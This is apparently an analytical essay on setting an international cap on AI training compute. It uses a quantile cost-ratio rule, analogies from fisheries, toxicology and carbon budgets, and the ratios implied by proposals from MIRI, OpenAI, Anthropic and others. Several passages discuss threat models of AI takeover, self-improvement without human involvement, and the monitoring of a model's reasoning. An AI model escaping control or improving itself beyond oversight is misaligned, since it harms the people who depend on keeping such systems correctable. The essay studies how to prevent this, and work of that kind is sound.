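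One part of the method carries over well. Shertzer and colleagues let the actual catch differ from the quota, and found that managers with more precise control could set larger quotas at the same risk. Suppose that the largest training run anyone carries out differs from the cap by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude. With r at 100, the best cap in the illustrative distribution drops from 24.5 to

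28 − 2.33·√(1.5² + 1²) = 23.8

so poor enforcement would cost lawful developers about four fifths of their permitted compute. This probably understates the effect, since people who evade a cap only ever exceed it.

### Concentrations that harm one species in twenty

Toxicologists test a chemical on perhaps ten species in a laboratory and have to set a limit that protects hundreds of others. They usually fit a distribution to the concentrations at which the tested species suffer harm, then find the concentration that would harm only 5% of species. They call this the HC5, for hazardous concentration.

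The US Environmental Protection Agency still uses its 1985 *Guidelines for Deriving Numerical National Water Quality Criteria* to protect aquatic life. For short exposures, regulators rank the tested genera (groups of closely related species) from most to least sensitive and use the four nearest the 5% point to estimate the concentration that would harm one genus in twenty. They then halve that estimate, because the underlying tests measure the concentration that kills half the animals, which is too high for a limit.

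Hickey and Craig (2012) describe how regulators in the European Union divide the HC5 by an assessment factor between 1 and 5 to get the level at which they expect no harm. The risk manager picks the factor by judgment, without a statistical rule.

The 5% quantile does not imply an r of 19, because the 5% is a share of species and would still be 5% if toxicologists knew the sensitivity of every species exactly, but X is a single number that nobody knows. Any given limit is also too high for the most sensitive species and stricter than necessary for the rest, whereas a compute cap is wrong in only one direction.

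The better comparison is with the toxicologists' uncertainty about the HC5 itself. Suppose they have tested ten species, and the base-10 logarithms of the harmful concentrations have a mean of 2, which is 100 micrograms per litre, and a standard deviation of 0.7. If these logarithms follow a bell curve, the usual estimate of the HC5 is 1.70 standard deviations below the mean, or 6.5 micrograms per litre. This is a median estimate, so there is a 50% chance that the true HC5 is lower, which corresponds to an r of 1. If the risk manager divides the estimate by the largest assessment factor, 5, the limit falls to 1.3. That limit has about a 92% chance of being low enough, which corresponds to an r of about 12. To be 95% sure, the manager would need a limit of 0.9. The risk manager therefore decides how cautious the limit is by choosing the assessment factor, without having to state a cost ratio.

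### Carbon budgets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published carbon budgets in its 2021 report on the physical science. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming exceeds a certain level. It is easy to calculate because warming is roughly proportional to total emissions. The IPCC takes the temperature limit, subtracts the warming so far and the further warming it expects from other gases, and divides the rest by the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide. That last figure is quite uncertain, with a best estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes and a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

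Because of this uncertainty, the IPCC gives several budgets for each temperature. These are the ones for 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2020:

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget, billion tonnes | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 900 | 0.2 |
| 33% | 650 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 |
| 67% | 400 | 2 |
| 83% | 300 | 5 |

The IPCC doesn't recommend any of these rows. A government that plans around the 67% budget acts as if a tonne emitted above the true budget were twice as bad as a tonne of needless restraint, and one that plans around the 83% budget acts as if the extra tonne were five times as bad. The two budgets differ by 100 billion tonnes, about two and a half years of emissions at roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that pace the 83% budget runs out in the middle of 2027.

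Carbon budgets fit the quantile rule better than loss of control over AI does in one respect, because harm grows gradually as warming passes 1.5°C, a level that governments chose in the Paris Agreement, and nothing sudden has to happen there. However, the stated chances of staying below 1.5°C leave out part of the uncertainty. The IPCC separately lists uncertainty about how temperature will respond once net emissions reach zero, which could change the budget by 420 billion tonnes in either direction. That is more than the whole budget for a 67% chance, so a government that relies on an 83% chance may have a smaller one.

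Governments can also revise a carbon budget as evidence improves. People could in principle remove some of the carbon dioxide later, although that would not bring back an extinct species.

### What these ratios would mean for compute

If negotiators accepted the same chances of overshoot for a compute cap, the illustrative distribution would give these results:

| Source of the chance | Chance of overshoot | Implied r | Cap T |
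|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic fishery at target size, since 2020 | 45% | 1.2 | 27.8 |
| The same fishery, 2011 policy | 40% | 1.5 | 27.6 |
| 67% carbon budget | 33% | 2 | 27.3 |
| 83% carbon budget | 17% | 5 | 26.6 |
| 5% quantile | 5% | 19 | 25.5 |

All these caps are at least ten times higher than 24.5, the best cap when r is 100. Negotiators therefore can't adopt another field's accepted chance of overshoot without asking how that field's mistakes compare with theirs. A ratio between 1 and 5 may be about right for somebody who expects governments to notice and contain a dangerous model, as fishery managers notice an excessive catch, but it is far too low for somebody who expects the first dangerous model to leave no chance of recovery.

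An implied ratio also assumes that the people who set the limit solved the problem correctly. Experiments give reason to doubt that.

### People order too close to the average

In 2000 Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon published an experiment in which business students played the newspaper seller. The students knew that demand in each round was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12. In one condition a unit cost 3, so the best order was 225. In the other a unit cost 9, so each leftover unit cost the seller 9 and each missed sale cost 3, and the best order was 75.

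The students ordered about 177 units on average when units were cheap and about 134 when they were expensive. Average demand was 150, so they adjusted in the right direction but much too little, covering about a third of the distance to the best order in the first case and about a fifth in the second.

The second condition resembles the compute cap, with r at 3, and the mistake was costly there. A seller who orders 75 units can expect a profit of about 112 a round, compared with about 43 for ordering 134. When units are cheap, ordering 177 instead of 225 reduces expected profit by less than 5%.

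Dislike of risk can't explain both results, because it would make people order too little in both conditions. Schweitzer and Cachon also ran a version with demand between 901 and 1,200, so no sensible order could lose money, and the pattern remained. They suggested that people may start from average demand and adjust too little, or may want to avoid the regret of ordering the wrong amount.

Later experiments tested other explanations, including that people make random errors, which would pull orders towards the middle because there is more room to err in that direction. In 2010, Mirko Kremer, Stefan Minner and Luk Van Wassenhove tested this by giving students the same choice with and without the story about ordering stock. The students' choices depended on the story, which should not happen if the errors were random.

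In a study Gary Bolton and Elena Katok published in 2008, people's orders improved only gradually with practice over 100 rounds. Telling players what other orders would have earned made little difference. Making them commit to one order for ten rounds at a time helped more, probably because they could no longer react to each day's demand. Bolton, Axel Ockenfels and Ulrich Thonemann reported in 2012 that experienced purchasing managers showed the same bias as students.

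Regret would have a particularly strong influence on a compute cap, because the best cap nearly always looks too low in hindsight and a negotiator who wants to avoid looking wrong will want a higher one. Suppose r is 100 and negotiators moved only 22% of the way from the median to the best cap, as the students did when units were expensive. They would set the cap at 27.2, with a 30% chance of overshoot and an expected loss of about 30 units of b, compared with 4 at the best cap. The 22% comes from a game in which r was 3, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure at 100, but even people who went three quarters of the way would choose a cap more than seven times too high.

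The same bias might explain part of the fishery numbers. A council that accepts a 45% chance of overfishing may have judged correctly that the two mistakes are almost equally bad, or it may have drifted towards the middle. We can't tell which from the figures alone. But P* falls as a stock shrinks, which suggests that the council at least moves it in the right direction when the costs change.

Fishery law also contains a partial remedy. The council chooses its policy on risk, but it may not then set a catch limit above the one a scientific committee recommends. For compute, negotiators could agree on a cost ratio, or directly on a chance of overshoot, before they see the forecasts for X, and bind themselves to whatever cap follows. They might still drift towards the middle when they choose the ratio or chance, but they couldn't do so again when they set the cap.

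### Games with a threshold that nobody can see

Unlike the newspaper seller's order, which one person decides, a compute cap depends on several governments keeping to it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this harder problem with games about climate change. In their 2012 experiment, students played in groups of ten. Each student received money and could buy up to 20 chips, which represented cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before choosing, players could propose a group target and pledge a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

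When everybody knew that the threshold was 150, most groups avoided the loss. If each player buys 15 chips, each pays €6, and anyone who buys one fewer brings the €15 loss on everyone, including himself. Contributing is therefore in each player's own interest as long as he trusts the others to do the same. Groups also did well when the threshold was known but the size of the loss was uncertain.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Cooperation collapsed, and groups almost always lost the money. Until the group has bought 100 chips, an extra chip doesn't reduce the risk. After that, each chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, he gains €0.20 from a chip that costs him €1. A selfish player therefore buys none, even though each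 chip after the first 100 gains the whole group €2.

A follow-up study in 2014 varied the width of the range. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, and behaviour changed sharply between the two. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the change should come at a range about 16 chips wide, because one more €1 chip repays the player who buys it only when the range is narrower than that. If so, research that reduced uncertainty about the threshold might not improve cooperation until the range narrowed past that point, when it might improve it a great deal.

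Uncertainty about X is far wider than that. In the illustrative distribution, a government that trained at 25 under a cap of 24.5 would raise the chance of overshoot from 1% to 2.3%. It could correctly say that its run would very probably do no harm, and every other government could say the same about its own small excess.

But the game probably exaggerates the difficulty in one way. In the game, the danger depends on everyone's chips added together, so each player pays for a chip alone while all ten benefit. With training compute, the danger depends mostly on the largest single run. Suppose ten equal countries would share the harm from a catastrophe equally. A country that exceeds the cap gains the use of its own larger models and bears a tenth of the harm, whether it acts alone or all ten exceed the cap together. Its private cost ratio equals the world's, so if the cap is right for the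 world, breaking it also leaves the country worse off.

That changes if a larger model is valuable partly because rivals don't have one, as in war and some kinds of trade. Suppose being the only country to exceed the cap is worth ten times as much to a country as exceeding it along with everyone else. Its private ratio is then 10, while the world's is 100, so it would prefer a cap of 26.0 to one of 24.5. Any country that expects a rival to cheat also has less reason to hold back, because its own restraint would not prevent the catastrophe.

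An agreed cap could help by giving each government a known threshold, even though X remains uncertain, if exceeding the cap reliably leads to a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could only make promises, but a treaty can include inspections and penalties. Inspectors would have to be able to detect a run above the cap, and other governments would have to be willing to punish it. The experiments tested neither condition.

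Relying on student subjects is less of a problem for the newspaper-seller result than for the threshold games, because experienced managers made the same mistake as the students. In the threshold games, students played anonymously with €15 at stake, while governments negotiate for years, employ experts, know who broke an earlier promise and can retaliate. Negotiators who could lose a country may be much more careful than those students, but they may also face lobbying. The newspaper seller gets feedback every day and still improves slowly, and nobody setting a compute cap would get a hundred rounds of practice.

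## The caps proposed for AI and the cost ratios they imply

Nobody who has proposed a cap on training compute seems to have published a cost ratio for it. A cap and a distribution for X are enough to work one out, though. At the best cap F(T) = 1/(1 + r), so

r = (1 − F(T))/F(T)

This is the implied cost ratio, the same calculation that gave ratios for fishing quotas and carbon budgets.

Economists have inferred cost ratios from forecasts in the same way. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann studied IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. Tests of forecasts usually assume that errors in the two directions are equally bad, so a forecaster with good reason to avoid one more than the other fails. Elliott and colleagues instead assumed that the forecasters used their information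 well, and estimated which lopsided loss would make their forecasts the best ones. If the loss on each side is proportional to the size of the error, the estimate depends roughly on how often the forecasts were too high. If the deficit turns out below the forecast one year in four, the forecaster behaves as if a forecast that is too high were three times as bad as one that is too low.

They could count because they had a series of forecasts and knew what had happened. A cap is a single decision and X may never come to light, so we have to supply the distribution ourselves. These are the ratios for four round numbers, using the illustrative distribution (median 28, standard deviation 1.5) and two others with the same median:

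| Cap T | Chance of overshoot | Implied r | Implied r if the standard deviation is 1 | Implied r if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.38% | 260 | 32,000 | 10 |
| 25 | 2.3% | 43 | 740 | 5.3 |
| 26 | 9.1% | 10 | 43 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 25% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Someone who supports a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore think that overshoot is hundreds of times as bad as undershoot, or may think it is ten times as bad and be very unsure where danger begins. The median matters as much as the spread. Suppose two people both put r at 100 and the standard deviation at 1.5. If one has a median of 27.5 for X and the other has a median of 30.5, the first will want a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the second a cap of 10²⁷. So a thousandfold gap between two proposed caps doesn't show that their supporters disagree about the cost ratio.

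If a catastrophe instead has a fixed cost K, the hazard condition can also be used to find the K that a cap implies. It equals b divided by the hazard rate at the cap, or about 130b for a cap at 24, 27b at 25, 8b at 26 and 3.5b at 27.

### The same caps under published forecasts

The cost ratio a cap implies depends heavily on which forecast of transformative AI the negotiators believe. The table compares two forecasts, using the rough bell curves from the section on forecasts, with medians of 31.5 for the Direct Approach and 36.5 for GATE (taking 33 as GATE's 10% quantile). The last column uses the version of GATE's curve in which danger begins about 4 orders of magnitude before full automation.

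| Cap T | Implied r, Direct Approach | Implied r, GATE | Implied r, GATE with earlier danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14 | 420,000 | 160 |
| 25 | 9 | 79,000 | 72 |
| 26 | 6 | 17,000 | 35 |
| 27 | 4 | 4,000 | 18 |

If we take GATE's figure as the danger point, a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP makes sense only at a cost ratio that, in the earlier examples, required counting the people of a million-year future. Under the Direct Approach, the same cap looks almost lenient because the curve is so wide. But if we remove the part of that curve below 10²⁵ FLOP, on the grounds that models of that size have proved safe, the chance of overshoot at 10²⁴ is zero and no finite ratio can justify the cap. A cap below the size of existing models therefore needs some reason beyond the cost ratio.

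### The proposals and their reasons

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one of the first treaties of this kind in 2023 to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Its main provision bans developing AI systems above a compute threshold that the parties agree on. It also commits them to emergency plans and to negotiations on an agency that would enforce the ban.

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes the highest cap. Aguirre wants to stop developers from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while leaving them free to build powerful tools. He would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10²⁰ FLOP a second. On the illustrative distribution, his training cap implies an r of 3, but that ratio probably doesn't reflect how he weighs the two errors. In early 2025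 the cap was above every known training run, so it would not have restricted developers at first, and it is easier to get governments to sign a limit that has no immediate effect.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, concentrates on enforcement. Its proposed system, which it calls a "pause button", would track and license chips and build the limit into them, so that they stopped working above it. If that worked, the largest run anyone carried out would stay closer to the cap. The same cost ratio would then support a higher cap, as more precise control of fishing boats supports a larger quota.

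The lowest number and the longest justification come from MIRI. Its draft agreement, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs around a million dollars.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train a model, including models that existed before the agreement.
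- Anyone who wants to train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must get approval in advance and let inspectors watch.

The parties could change all three later, and could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

The three limits don't imply a single cost ratio. The 10²² limit is a threshold for monitoring, and a monitored developer loses only some time and privacy. Undershoot therefore does so little harm that a very low threshold can be sensible even if overshoot would do only moderate harm. Treating 10²² as a cap would give a misleading r of about 32,000. The post-training limit concerns a different unknown, the amount of further training that would make an existing model dangerous. The illustrative distribution covers only models trained from scratch, so negotiators would need a second forecast. The total chance of overshoot would be close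 to the sum of the chances under the training cap and the post-training limit.

MIRI would also let people keep using every existing model, however large. This matters for the implied ratio because, under a cap at 24, people would lose newer and more specialised models between 24 and the frontier but keep ones of roughly the same ability. Suppose an order of magnitude of undershoot is a tenth as bad below the frontier as above it. The r of 260 at a cap of 24 then means that overshoot is 26 times as bad as an order of magnitude of undershoot above the frontier, which is a much less extreme judgment.

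### The driver in the fog

MIRI defends a low cap despite the uncertainty by comparing the world to a driver in fog who should slam on the brakes because there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

Suppose the driver thinks the cliff is equally likely to be anywhere in the next W orders of magnitude, and that going over it costs a fixed K. The chance of going over is 1/W per order of magnitude at the start, so the next small step costs K/W and brings a benefit of b. She should brake at once if

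K > W·b

She should brake if the catastrophe is worse than giving up every order of magnitude in which the cliff might be. The hazard rate keeps rising as she drives on, because less road remains where the cliff could be.

With W at 10, the driver should brake now only if K is more than ten times b. The earlier cost estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Suppose going over the cliff brings a 20% chance of extinction, and each order of magnitude of undershoot is equivalent to 1.4 years of delay. If a year's delay loses 2% of what extinction would destroy, K is about 7b, and she should go on for another three orders of magnitude. If it loses 0.2%, K is about 71b, and she should brake now.

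The formula also poses a problem for MIRI. The less the driver knows about the distance to the cliff, the larger W is, and the weaker her reason to brake now. If the cliff could be anywhere in the next 100 orders of magnitude, K would have to exceed 100b to justify braking now. If she also thinks there is only an even chance that a cliff exists, K would have to exceed 200b, ignoring the benefits of extremely large runs. The driver's decision is obvious because we picture the cliff as possibly just in front of the car.

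MIRI gives a separate reason to think the danger is near. It points out that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out their models giving substantial help to novices who want to make biological or chemical weapons, that there is anecdotal evidence of AI speeding up AI development, and that AI could plausibly do frontier research by itself in a couple of years. It also thinks that tests of existing models are poor, so nobody knows in a deep sense how capable they are. The case for stopping depends on the danger being near. Somebody who accepts that it is should expect a high hazard rate just ahead and stop scaling at almost any serious estimate of K, while somebody who thinks the nearest danger is five orders of magnitude of compute away can accept everything MIRI says about uncertainty and keep scaling.

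The analogy also understates the harm of braking. The driver loses an afternoon, whereas Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. A delay that long raises the cost of undershoot. In the earlier example based on Jones's 2025 values, models that would make everybody 10% richer arrived 1.4 years late, and r was about 126. If the same models arrive 20 years late, people lose two years of consumption and r is 9. The best cap in the illustrative distribution is then 26.1. If each order of magnitude instead adds 50 points of extinction risk, as somebody who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone might assume, r is 45 and the best cap is 25.0.

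So the longer the halt that MIRI expects, the harder it is to justify a cap of 10²⁴ by the interests of people now alive. Supporters of the cap could still defend it by counting future generations, putting X lower than the illustrative distribution does, or arguing that existing models already offer most of what people would want from AI.

Scher and colleagues use a different comparison. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and call tolerating such a risk wholly inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, must take strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A chance a hundred times smaller than 10% is 0.1%, which as a chance of overshoot would imply an r of 999 and a cap of 23.4, even lower than MIRI's. But the comparison leaves out what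 society gives up. Strict safety rules still let a nuclear reactor produce electricity, while a ban on training a model forgoes all its benefits. Scher and colleagues list the downsides of their agreement, including lost benefits, harm to industry and financial markets, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They judge these smaller than the danger but don't measure both on a common scale.

### Why MIRI's cap is below models it considers safe

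A driver who brakes stops where she is, and the equivalent for compute would be a cap at the largest run that has proved safe. Tsur and Zemel's manager does the same with the water level when the penalty is large. MIRI's cap is lower than even the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and the largest models took perhaps a hundred times as much as R1.

Most of the difference comes from the expected fall in required compute before an agreement might begin. If required compute falls twentyfold each year, as MIRI estimates, a safe level of 26.7 drops to about 24.1 by then (see the section on algorithms). With the older threefold estimate, it drops only to 25.7, so somebody who prefers that estimate could accept the rest of the argument and ask for a cap about fifty times higher.

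MIRI also hopes, but isn't certain, that the dangerous level is above today's best models. It isn't sure how far above, and recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. With r at 100, negotiators have to be 96% sure that they would have noticed the danger before they can keep the cap at the largest existing model (see the earlier section). MIRI is unlikely to be that sure, because it has a low opinion of present-day tests.

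A low cap also protects the rest of the agreement. If systems that could do AI research by themselves became widespread, inspectors would find the ban on research much harder to enforce, and without that ban X would keep falling. On this view, overshoot starts to cause harm below superintelligence, at the point where the treaty stops working.

MIRI considered the argument that a higher cap would be easier to monitor, but decided not to give it much weight. Inspectors would notice a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips far more easily than a run of 10²⁴ on 1,000. MIRI's choice is questionable under the quantile rule, because the chance of overshoot depends on what people actually train. A cap of 10²⁵ could be safer in practice than one of 10²⁴ if it were much harder to evade. MIRI doubts that inspectors can reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100 chips, the size at which its rules begin.

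MIRI says that even with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the world would be gambling that nobody could use existing algorithms and data to train a superintelligence below the cap. It therefore accepts some chance that the cap is too high, though it has not said how large a chance.

### Objections to a fixed low cap

One common objection is that compute is the wrong thing to prohibit. Like Heim and Koessler, the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a compute threshold should only trigger closer scrutiny, partly because better algorithms keep changing how capable a model can be for a given amount of compute. MIRI accepts that algorithms have this effect, but replies that its agreement would also restrict research on algorithms and, to some extent, improvements in data, so compute would predict a model's ability better than it does now. This is a fair answer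 as long as the research ban holds, but the cap then can't be judged separately from that ban, which is the part of the agreement inspectors would find hardest to check.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay in a personal newsletter, raises another objection, about timing. It starts from the same uncertainty as MIRI and reaches the opposite conclusion. If nobody knows when the critical period will come, nobody can time a pause to coincide with it. A pause that comes too early stops progress when safety work isn't especially useful, and keeps people from learning when the critical period will be. The essay instead favors controls that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a variable tax or a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

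The quantile rule omits this cost because it treats the choice of a cap as a single decision and ignores the value of learning. Under a cap of 10²⁴, developers would produce no new evidence about whether 10²⁷ is safe, though they could still study existing models. MIRI's thresholds are also adjustable, so its proposal is less rigid than the objection suggests. Better algorithms keep lowering X, so a fixed cap becomes looser over time.

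Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Scher and colleagues agree with part of this. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. They therefore want both countries to lead a coalition that tracks chips everywhere, though they concede that no government currently has the political will for it. They disagree with Amodei on safety, because they hold that nobody knows how to align advanced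 AI with human values. The two positions differ mostly about a, the cost of overshoot, which is small if careful developers can make a system above X safe and close to the value of everything if they can't.

### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

In late 2026 several groups proposed ways to slow AI development without capping training compute. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to A News, a Turkish news outlet, the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

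That essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to measure progress by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the loss L from the scaling laws. With natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 means 2.1. Pachocki published OpenAI's own values, measured on its internal code:

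| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | Reason productively in steps (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Transform fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects but can't name |

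He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better way to monitor what a model is doing than reading its written reasoning. Neither document gives a value for the limit, so we can't infer a cost ratio.

The quantile rule still applies, but because lower perplexity means a more capable model, the limit becomes a floor, and overshooting means setting the floor below the level at which danger begins. If, for illustration, someone's beliefs about the danger level follow a bell curve with a median of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the best floor is 0.73 when r is 10. When r is 100, it is 0.76, a level that OpenAI has already reached. A floor of 0.70 would imply an r of only 1.7.

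Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit doesn't have to be tightened every year to account for better algorithms in the main training run, because a developer who finds one gets a lower perplexity from the same compute. One METR employee, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also predict perplexity from smaller runs and could stop a run before it crossed the floor.

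The main weakness of a perplexity floor is that it ignores gains made after the main training run. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The danger level would therefore still shift as post-training improved, and the floor would need a separate limit on post-training, as MIRI's cap does. He also notes that companies use different test data, and that nobody knows the lowest perplexity any model could reach. Near that minimum, a small drop in perplexity corresponds to a large gain in intelligence. The cost ratio is therefore unlikely to be constant per hundredth of log-perplexity, and negotiators would have to estimate r close to the floor they were considering. Outside inspectors can count chips, but to check a model's perplexity they would need access to the model and a common set of secret test data.

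### Capability thresholds and waiting periods

Amodei published his essay a few hours before OpenAI published its own. He outlines a law with five principles, which include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and a way to pace frontier AI development. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that, rather than cap compute, he would block the training or release of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay proposes no values. This is the site's paraphrase, so it is a safe guide only to the general direction of his preference.

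A capability threshold removes much of the uncertainty about X. If the law prohibits models that can design a new pathogen, nobody has to guess how many FLOP that takes. The test result is still uncertain, because a model may be able to do more than its score shows. The critical-fractile rule determines how far below the dangerous level to set the threshold. Suppose that danger begins at a true score of 100 on some test and that, given only the test result, a model's true score is normally distributed around its measured score with a standard deviation of 5. If r is 100, the agency should block every model that scores above 88.

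This margin is easier to justify than one on compute, because testers can measure the error by examining the same model in several ways, but MIRI's objection to tests after training still applies. A capability threshold could stop the release of a dangerous model, but it could stop the training only if the agency could reliably forecast the result.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period. According to Diario TI, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decided, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei admits is much shorter.

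The newsvendor formula fits this problem well, because it is uncertain how long people will take to discover what is wrong with a new model, and the wait can be too short or too long. Here the longer wait is the cautious choice, so the best wait is the r/(1 + r) quantile of the discovery time. Suppose that time has a median of 30 days and typically varies by a factor of two in either direction (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as for X). The best wait is then 76 days if r is 10 and 151 days if r is 100. Waits of 60 and 90 days imply ratios of about 5 and 17. A wait of 14 days implies a ratio of 0.16, which means treating an unnecessary day as about six times as bad as a missing one.

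That last figure probably doesn't reflect Anthropic's view of the danger. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would delay all of them together, so a day's delay costs the company much more than it costs the public. The distribution of how long faults take to appear is also easier to estimate than that of X, since developers release several models a year and can record the time for each. The record would still omit any fault that was never found.

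### Moving compute away from capability research

The AI Futures Project would limit how companies use their compute rather than the size of a training run. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a simpler limit of 15% of compute for capability research from January 2027.

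To enforce it, companies would record what every chip is doing, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a report every two weeks. They warn that companies with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic method, but think further measures could hold the error to about 6%. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a training cap needs something similar, because developers can get around nearly any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

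The quantile rule doesn't apply to a limit on the share of compute, because there is no share at which danger begins. A company with enough chips could still train a model above any given X within a 15% limit. Total compute also keeps growing. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If it cut that to 15% but its total compute grew fourfold a year, as the largest training runs have, it would be using as much compute for capability research as before in about a year.

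Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the limit would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by one year. With Bostrom's death rates, people now alive would lose 2.4% of V from a year's delay, so the limit is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 2.4 percentage points. With Jones's figures for faster growth alone and γ at 2, the threshold is 0.2 points. Larsen and Dean think the year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare a lasting agreement, such as MIRI's. On that view, the limit's benefit depends almost entirely on what governments would do with the time.

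It is also unclear whether compute for safety should come from capability research. In Gan's model of a laboratory's budget, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, extra safety research early on reduces it to 51% using only compute taken from customers. The best policy he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Taking compute only from customers worsens their service but does not delay capabilities. His result depends on how productive he assumes safety research to be. The AI Futures Project, which also wants the extra time gained by slowing capability research, would give customers more compute.

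The rule is more useful for deciding when to start because here, unlike with X, forecasters have published distributions for the quantity the negotiators need. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can replace all of a company's programmers, and its members' median dates for that range from 2027 to 2030. Starting too early wastes some progress. If starting too late is nine times as bad per month as starting too early, the best date is the 10% quantile of the forecast. In Lifland's original forecast that was mid-2027, and he has since moved his median earlier.

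The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk directly, once auditors can run such a system. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the project suggests a limit of roughly 1% a month as an example. Three companies at that limit would reach a total risk of 40% in about 17 months. If these figures are treated as the chance of setting a cap too high, 1% implies a cost ratio of 99 and 40% implies 1.5. Neither ratio reflects how the project weighs setting a cap too high against setting it too low, because it chose the example by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk by itself while staying ahead of China, starting from a 75% risk at full speed. The project calls the resulting limit enormously high. Aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.
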